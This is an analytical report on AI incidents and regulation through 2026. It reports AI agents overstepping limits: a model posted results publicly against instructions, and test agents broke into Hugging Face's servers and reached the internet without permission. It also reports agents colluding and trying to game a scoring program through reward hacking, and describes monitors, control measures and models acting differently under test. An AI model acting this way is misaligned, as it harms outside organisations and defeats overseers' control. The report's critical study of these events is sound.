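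On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could deteriorate in long ones. Before launching its models, the company tested how they answered questions about suicide. But a model can answer one such question well and still respond badly after hundreds of messages, so those tests could miss the conversations in which a vulnerable person was most at risk.

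OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. The next month it estimated that in a given week, 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations that included explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This is an estimate of how many people in distress talk to ChatGPT, and some of them may be better off for doing so.

By then it was also harder to withdraw GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users who had become attached to the older model protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Collingridge had warned that a technology becomes difficult to control once people depend on it, although he was thinking mainly of investment and infrastructure.

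The lawsuits cannot establish how many deaths, if any, chatbots have caused overall. About nine people in 100,000 die by suicide worldwide each year. If ChatGPT's users were typical, about 72,000 of 800 million would die this way in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised or lowered their risk by 1 percent, about 720 more or fewer would die. No one could tell from individual cases which of these had happened, just as no doctor could tell which heart attacks Vioxx had caused. Conversation records may help a court decide whether OpenAI was negligent towards one person, but estimating the total effect would require comparing similar people who used chatbots differently. OpenAI holds much of the data researchers would need.

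## AI agents in 2026: harm before public release

The known harms from ChatGPT came after its public release. In 2026 the most serious incidents came from models that companies were still training, testing or using internally. These models ran as AI agents, which take actions through software tools over many steps with little supervision. A chatbot affects the world mostly through what people do with its answers, but an agent can run programs and contact other computers itself, so it can harm people outside the company during a test, before anyone has decided whether to release it.

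### A long-running model inside OpenAI

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that during limited internal use the model often kept trying to get past restrictions, where earlier models usually gave up.

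In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its result only on the company's internal messaging system, but it posted it on the contest's public page. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the idea, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. The idea was harmless, but closing the entry would not have contained a dangerous one either.

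OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. Many of its safety controls checked one action at a time, but on a long task a model can take steps that each look acceptable and together lead to something the user would not have approved. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that reviews a whole session and can stop it. Engineers then replayed a small set of tasks that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and saw no serious recurrence in the first several weeks.

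OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It supports the claim that use reveals faults that tests miss. But this was a small, monitored trial that the company could end at any time, so it resembled Phase I of a drug trial more than the launch of ChatGPT. A safety-first regulator would want such a trial too. The episode is therefore poor evidence for learning from public release, which is what OpenAI had usually meant by "iterative deployment".

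The evidence that the repairs worked is also limited. Replaying old failures mainly tests whether the safeguards catch those failures, and a few weeks without incident can rule out only new kinds of failure that are fairly common.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On the day it published that conclusion, OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system and a limited amount of private data. Agents were also breaking into OpenAI's own research network until 19 July. A research model that OpenAI had never intended to release was mainly responsible.

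The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which each had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and agents stuck on these looked for solutions elsewhere. OpenAI later asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, they found a way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. OpenAI's version of that program did not make the check they were worried about, so the attack gained them no points.

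OpenAI had several warnings. Agents first left messages for one another on 12 May and first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. An internal team noticed both behaviours in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. The security team repaired it, but the leaders of that response did not know what the other team had seen, and the tests resumed within days. By 11 July agents were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI received no alert about them until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. The Comet's operator made a similar mistake in 1954, when it resumed flights after fixes that did not address the actual fault.

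In May, OpenAI had a small, early failure that had not yet hurt anyone outside the company, the kind that defenders of trial and error hope for. The company did not learn from it in time because the information never reached the people who could have stopped the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

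Holding back the model's release would not have helped, because OpenAI had no plans to release it. The agents were also running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, because the test was meant to measure what the agents could do. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the safeguards on those products would have detected the attack. A rule that only required more testing before release could have increased the danger by causing companies to run more tests of this kind. Drug law deals with the same problem by letting the FDA halt a trial before anyone is harmed. It also requires volunteers' consent, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

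OpenAI's rules also focused on release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required adequate safeguards before deployment for any model with "High" capability in a dangerous field. It also required them during development only for models at the next level, "Critical", which no OpenAI model had yet been judged to reach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covered models released outside the company but only some risks from internal use.

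The outside investigation was useful but small. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the company asked them to study only the events of 7 to 13 July. This left out the weeks in which the behaviour had developed. OpenAI's own analysis suggests those weeks were important, because a training run that contributed to the model had rewarded complex cheating, which became more common during the run. METR has since called for independent investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, work it expects could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

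OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agreed but thought it might be the last one people get. The harm was modest, and the agents left a long written record of what they were doing. A more capable group might do more damage and leave less evidence.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had similar trouble. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that one of them, Mythos 5, published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. At the end of August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external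 cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described incidents outside OpenAI, including his own company's, as less severe than the Hugging Face attack. That seems fair, given what both companies have disclosed. But two companies that train their models separately had the same kind of accident within a few months, so one team's carelessness is probably not the only cause.

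### Three release decisions

Both companies became more cautious about release in 2026, as three decisions illustrate. The details of the two OpenAI decisions come mainly from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

| Model | Evidence of danger | Decision | What the company withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Great skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Anthropic gave access only to selected users | The model, from everyone else |
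| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Cyber abilities that OpenAI rated Critical | OpenAI released it in steps, starting with selected organisations | The strongest cyber abilities, except from a small group of testers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | OpenAI shelved a public release planned for October | The whole model |

Each company made its own decisions. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes the procedures each had in place the year before. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and reports to the company's leadership and a committee of its board. Anthropic refers its highest-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission.

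Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders time to repair their software before attackers had a similar tool, but it also denied the model to people who would have used it well. The restriction's value was temporary, because OpenAI expects other companies' models, including ones that anybody can download, to reach comparable abilities soon. Vetting customers also prevents only misuse by customers, so it would not have prevented the first of Anthropic's testing accidents, which happened in the same month as the restriction.

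With Astra, OpenAI applied its rules during development as well as at release. It decided on 7 August that the model might have reached the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that many Astra workloads were still on hold later that month, while engineers moved them to more secure systems. Release began on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first finding. OpenAI withheld certain abilities instead of the whole model, which let ordinary users benefit sooner, but this is safe only if the public version reliably refuses dangerous requests.

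The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is the closest of the three to the safety-first approach. In April 2025, OpenAI had launched the sycophantic version of GPT-4o although some testers felt that something was off. This time, it stopped the launch because of poor results in internal tests, before the public had used the model. But a model that exceeds its authority is also dangerous to run inside the company, even if it is never released.

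### The pauses in training

OpenAI also stopped some of its internal work twice. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to release. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success.) It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In July, eight days had passed between the break-in at Hugging Face and the alert that exposed it. During the August pause, the company extended its monitoring and set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

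On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, despite two months of work to prevent this. OpenAI says it contained the incident, which would be an improvement on July. The company then paused training of its most capable models.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used teams of agents to attack its defences and repaired the weaknesses they found, including previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Training resumed on 1 October, with internet access barred. OpenAI said its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that the agents missed or that would take more effort to exploit.

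Outsiders had not confirmed the repairs when OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its products' safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI itself decided when its repairs were good enough, whereas regulators made that decision for the Boeing 737 MAX, which they grounded for 20 months. OpenAI's 11-day pause may still have been long enough, because software is much quicker to change than an airliner.

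By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. In November California sued the company, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", as reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Both numbers suggest that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated failure, though neither is a count of organisations seriously harmed.

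### Safety cases before training

OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. It proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. Safety cases usually concern deployment, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, so the proposal would move the burden of proof much earlier.

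OpenAI's guidelines cover the main things that went wrong in July. Under them, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, strengthen the barriers around models in training, and keep records that nobody can alter. They should also watch agents live, and a run should stop automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert in time. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety, would review the case, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for its safety in their performance reviews.

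This would have given someone in July both the information and the authority to stop. But the review is less independent than in SUBSAFE, the submarine programme, which has a separate technical authority. OpenAI's reviewers all work for a company that loses money when a run is late. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that OpenAI's guidelines also leave out internal and external deployment. They would therefore not cover a finished model in internal use like the one OpenAI described on 20 July.

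OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. Engineers can expect a pump or valve to behave the same way once installed as it did in testing, but a model may behave differently because it recognises that it is in a test. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports that in December OpenAI described combining fixed tests with monitoring of real work and with other AI agents that search for misbehaviour. These searches can find a fault but can't measure how often it occurs in practice. Tests can also make models look less safe than they are. In one OpenAI study, the models that reasoned most about how they were being graded obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

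A safety case for training therefore needs evidence from running the model, which is part of what the case is supposed to make safe. Developers can reduce this problem by applying staged release inside the company, starting with short runs behind strong barriers and requiring a new argument before each longer or less restricted run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a similar sequence of isolation during research, tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse once the public has access.

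### Pacing, and the pledge to pause

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to help build its successors, which could speed up progress further, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly behaved agents could already do. He warned that within six to 12 months more powerful agents might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

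The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the co-founder's plan. Each company would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the aim and promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI.

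Seven months earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic had weakened its own commitment to stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how early company safety policies set conditions for halting development if protections were inadequate. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in those circumstances and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Its position is reasonable in that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one, but if every company acts on this argument, none will stop. Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so few will ever have a lead large enough to meet the condition.

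The communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He did not think the industry should regulate itself, however sincere Amodei was. The February change supports his view, because a company can change a promise it wrote itself.

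Anthropic's next step was more cautious than its policy seemed to require. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, though no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic was moving dozens of engineers, and later more than 100 other employees, to safety and security work. Smaller research runs continued and will make up for some of the lost time.

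The delay probably has little effect on Anthropic's overall speed. METR had recently estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, even if all work stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate. The delay still matters if the company uses the time to fix something it would otherwise have left broken. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, which suggests investors did not mind, though one day's price can move for many reasons.

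Amodei also announced that, after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in its own research to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Two weeks is enough for planned tests, but OpenAI took almost ten weeks from the agents' first message to work out what the agents were doing.

OpenAI published its own proposals hours later. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities, and for companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses each set threshold. They said OpenAI had paused without knowing whether rivals applied comparable standards, and that this had put it at a competitive disadvantage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)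 notes that they left open who would enforce the limits. Altman and Brockman would base the thresholds partly on how well a model predicts text, but outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's scores on this measure, and it misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing assurance. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to study its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised in September.

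Amodei still rejects a complete halt to AI development, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build the technology first. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he proposed putting the main commitments into law, including mandatory testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He no longer expects voluntary promises to bind the whole industry. He wants companies to assess the risks before each new training run, before internal use, and before release.

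## Government review of AI models before release

Until 2026 the American government tested new AI models only by agreement with the companies that built them. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) access to their major models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements left out some leading companies and did not let the public see the results. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at finding software flaws, and the White House was soon debating a wider system of review.

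### The order of June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these partners together, and the partners can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before its public release.

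Every step of the review is voluntary, so a developer can skip it or release a model that did badly in it. The order rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence, and it gives nobody a right they could enforce against the government in court. Even the American drug law of 1938 was stricter, because a company had to submit evidence and the FDA could refuse to allow the drug on the market.

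Trump had planned to sign a different version on 21 May but postponed the signing that day. He said of America's lead over China, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way," according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a Politico report that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had opposed the draft and OpenAI had supported it.

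The draft set a 90-day review period. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the review as mandatory, but it was voluntary in the leaked text that Gizmodo obtained. The administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea. Trump's change was therefore smaller than it looked, because it shortened a review that companies could already decline.

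According to the Congressional Research Service, the final version could miss a dangerous model if the developer declines to take part, the definition covers too few models, or the review is too short. The definition is narrow because it depends only on hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that often exceeded its instructions, would not qualify on those grounds. The timetable also assumes that the developer plans to share the model. OpenAI had no such plan for the research model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, so a review tied to release would have had no start date.

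### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The administration soon went beyond voluntary review. On 9 June, Anthropic published its safety assessment of two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic widened access to them, the White House invoked export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States. Anthropic said it could not enforce this in practice and had to shut the models down for everyone.

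The fullest account comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation that opposes the government's approach. Anthropic claimed that it had tested the model with government officials, who had assured the company that it was safe. The government acted after another company claimed to have found a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Cato, officials justified the controls with verbal evidence and produced no expert report. The Congressional Research Service says, more neutrally, that the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

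Anthropic negotiated privately with the White House, and the government lifted the controls after some weeks. Fable returned with tighter safeguards, which limit what it can do and more often pass a user's request to a weaker model. Meanwhile, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

The assurances and the later alarm could both have been sincere. Suppose testers try 3,000 ways to get around a model's safeguards and all fail. By the rule of three, they can conclude only that fewer than about one in 1,000 such attempts would succeed. If users then make 100,000 similar attempts, up to about 100 could work, and once somebody publishes one, other people can copy it. Attackers also invent methods that the testers never tried. The government therefore needs some power to act after release, even if the review before release was careful.

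Cato objects to how the government used that power. Nobody outside the government knew what had made the models too dangerous to use, or what would make them safe enough. The companies had no published standard to meet and no procedure for appeal, and the public learned what had happened from the press. Cato calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than a formal one. Cato also dislikes the FDA's methods, but the FDA has to give technical reasons tied to specific risks, and Congress has defined its powers.

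Some of this criticism is weaker than the rest. Cato blames the evaluation process that the June order set up, but the agencies had until 1 August to design that process, and the suspension had happened by 9 July. Cato also infers that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic says it had cooperated, so the case is better evidence that cooperating did not protect a company.

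The point about appeals is harder to answer. American courts can normally overturn a federal agency's arbitrary decisions, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from that kind of review. The government may have had to act quickly, and publishing the details of a working attack would have been reckless. But in an emergency, aviation regulators can also ground an aircraft at once, under a law written for that purpose, and they explain the danger to everyone who flies it.

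### The case for approval

Those who want a formal licence agree with Cato that the present system is too informal. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other organisations wrote to Senate leaders, arguing that the government rather than companies should set binding safety standards, and that independent evaluators should examine models before both internal and public use. They also wrote that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary access extends only as far as a company allows.

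In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, valued the FDA partly because the agency's control over drug sales makes companies produce information. An AI company has much less reason to pay for a study that might embarrass it. A regulator with the power to refuse a licence could demand such a study, for example on ChatGPT's effect on suicidal users.

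*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes what approval might involve for the largest AI projects. A developer would need permission to begin a large training run and again to deploy the finished model, and monitoring would continue afterwards. Requiring permission before training addresses the danger that a model could do harm before its release. Drug regulation largely avoids this danger because an untested drug is harmless in storage, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. The paper also lists serious difficulties, including how to specify when a model is ready, how to run reliable experiments on it and how to stop companies from deploying without permission.

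### Where the drug model fits badly

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, wrote a leading history of the FDA's power. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell asked whether the agency's methods would work for frontier models. They defined approval regulation as a minimum set of experiments combined with a licence that depends at least partly on the results. They concluded that simply copying this form of regulation would work poorly for frontier AI.

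One difficulty is defining the product. A drug is a fixed substance at a stated dose for a stated disease, but a developer can change a model's behaviour with further training, new standing instructions or new tools, and customers can make many of these changes too. If every change needed a new licence, OpenAI would have had to wait for permission to withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, but if no change did, it could have launched that update under the original model's licence. A regulator would have to decide which changes need a new licence. That would be hard, because the sycophancy came from a combination of small changes that had each looked harmless.

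Carpenter and Ezell also object that the harms of frontier AI are deeply uncertain. People running a drug trial usually know which outcomes they are counting, such as deaths or heart attacks, and can estimate how often these would happen without the drug. With frontier AI, nobody can list all the important harms, let alone assign them probabilities. The formula that Montazerhodjat and Lo used to set a standard for each disease requires estimates of the harm from a false approval and the share of drugs that work, and an AI regulator would have to guess the equivalents of both.

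AI models may also harm people who never chose to use them, and if a model's files leak or its developer publishes them, anyone can keep a copy. By contrast, a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, and the harm stops growing when the company withdraws it. Both differences make a mistaken approval more harmful, which strengthens the case for checking models before release. But a licence is less effective when a regulator can't recall the copies. Testing a model is also risky in a way that a drug trial with 50 volunteers is not, because the harm may spread beyond the people taking part.

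The work of building an AI system is also divided among many organisations. One company may train a model, another adapt it, and a third connect it to a hospital's records. The FDA can hold one manufacturer responsible for the evidence about a drug, but the danger from an AI system may come from a combination that none of the three companies tested.

Carpenter and Ezell thought governments could overcome some of the difficulties of approving AI models by learning from lighter forms of AI regulation and from better testing methods. The FDA's powers also grew step by step, though mostly after disasters. Mandatory incident reports and independent tests would be useful even if licensing never followed, because regulators could use them to learn which tests predict real problems.

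### The bills before Congress

By December 2026 members of Congress had turned these ideas into several detailed proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Representative Lori Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

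Anthropic has also circulated its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico obtained in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's terms.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Who tests | When the government could block a model | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order | None | Federal agencies | Never, under the order itself | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
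| MONITOR Act | A licence before release | Independent organisations | Whenever it withholds approval | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government safety standards, possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Government evaluators inside the companies | When a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Emergency powers almost at once, most other rules after 18 months |
| FRONTIER Act | Safety plans, audits and incident reports | Licensed independent organisations | On "imminent catastrophic risk" (July version) | Main regulations within 180 days (July version) |
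| Anthropic's draft | Periodic evaluation | Registered evaluators, whom the companies may pay | On a foreseeable, imminent risk of very large harm | Evaluators report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing |

The proposals also differ in how they determine which models they cover. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A developer can calculate that number before training, so it knows early whether the law applies. But the number measures computation rather than danger, and a better training method may produce the same abilities with fewer operations. The NSA's threshold measures an ability directly, but only in a model that already exists, and outsiders can't see what the threshold is.

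A bill that poorly defines the incidents it covers can exclude the one that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after an incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack met neither condition. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, which on a literal reading would exclude a brand-new system.

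The FRONTIER Act handles this better. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), the July text counts any loss of control as a critical safety incident. The exception for planned evaluations applies to a model that deceives its developer. The SAFE draft goes further by requiring tests before internal use as well as before release.

### When could the government say no?

Under the MONITOR Act, a company must win approval to release a model, so the model stays unreleased if the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's draft lets the release go ahead unless the government can establish a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide under a rule like the MONITOR Act's, without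 knowing that the drug caused limb defects, and her evidence could not have met a standard like the one in Anthropic's draft.

The word "imminent" is hard to apply even to a familiar danger. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA's estimate implied roughly a one-in-a-hundred chance of a second crash within about four months, a foreseeable risk of killing more than 50 people. A lawyer could argue that a second crash was imminent, because it might happen on any day, or that it was not, because it would probably not happen that winter. Congress could avoid some of this dispute by stating how likely the harm must be, though nobody can yet calculate that probability for AI models as well as aviation engineers can for aircraft.

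*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The government imposed export controls on Fable without needing the proof the draft would require. Anthropic had an obvious interest in preventing a repeat, but so would any company that wanted to know the rules in advance. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals sensible and said the company had been promoting them since June.

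On 30 November, six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed considerably stronger rules. The government could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed set limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. A developer would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed the new rules. The October draft would have overridden some state laws, but Amodei now wants states to be free to set stricter ones.

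The SAFE draft comes closest to Amodei's idea of pacing. Its regulator could limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, or the resources companies put into development. It could also require a set level of human oversight, a power that Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. No drug law has a similar rule, because a new medicine doesn't help its maker invent the next one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who thinks slowing down is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

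A company that disagreed with the Commerce Department would usually have a better chance of appeal under a new statute than Anthropic had over Fable. Unless Congress says otherwise, courts can review most federal agency decisions and check whether the agency followed the standard in the law. How much this protects a company depends on how specific the standard is, because it is easier to show that a regulator misjudged a $1 billion threshold than that it was wrong to find a model unacceptably dangerous. The stricter bills would therefore give the government more freedom to prevent harm and give companies fewer grounds to challenge its decisions in court.

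### Who does the testing?

The MONITOR Act, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft all rely on independent organisations to test models, and these may have better engineers than a new government office could hire. But Anthropic's draft lets a company pay its evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, so the company could still give next year's contract to whichever evaluator was easiest to satisfy. Boeing's certification of the 737 MAX had a similar weakness, because Boeing paid the people who judged the plane's safety. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning evaluators itself and charging the companies a fee.

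The SAFE draft avoids it by using government evaluators inside the companies. Those evaluators would need to understand the models as well as the people who built them do, and there would need to be enough evaluators that companies don't wait months for a test. The FDA had too few reviewers until fees from drug companies paid for more.

AI companies have agreed to outside audits before any of these bills has become law. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to maintain internal safety controls, appoint an external auditor and set up a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. He then created a Super Intelligence Force to oversee the accord, and the force has given frontier developers until 31 December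 to hire their auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that one company going back on its promises could be enough to endanger the public. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own safety plan will also pass a company that followed a bad plan. The FRONTIER Act has this limitation too, because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

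The accord and the June order are both voluntary on paper, but after the Fable suspension, few companies are likely to treat a White House request as optional. Hashim and colleagues, who favour strong regulation, think the MONITOR Act's licence would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Cato, which wants less regulation, describes that approach in nearly the same way.

### Laws already in force

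California was the first state to regulate frontier models, with a law called SB 53 that took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety plan and, when they release a new model, an assessment of its risks. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines a catastrophe by the same figures that Anthropic's draft uses, 50 people or $1 billion. California uses them to determine which risks a company must plan for and disclose, while the draft uses them to determine when the government may stop a model.

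Illinois followed with SB 315, which adds independent audits. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported the bill's passage shortly before Trump signed his order. As the title suggests, companies and investors who resisted a federal law left the states free to write their own.

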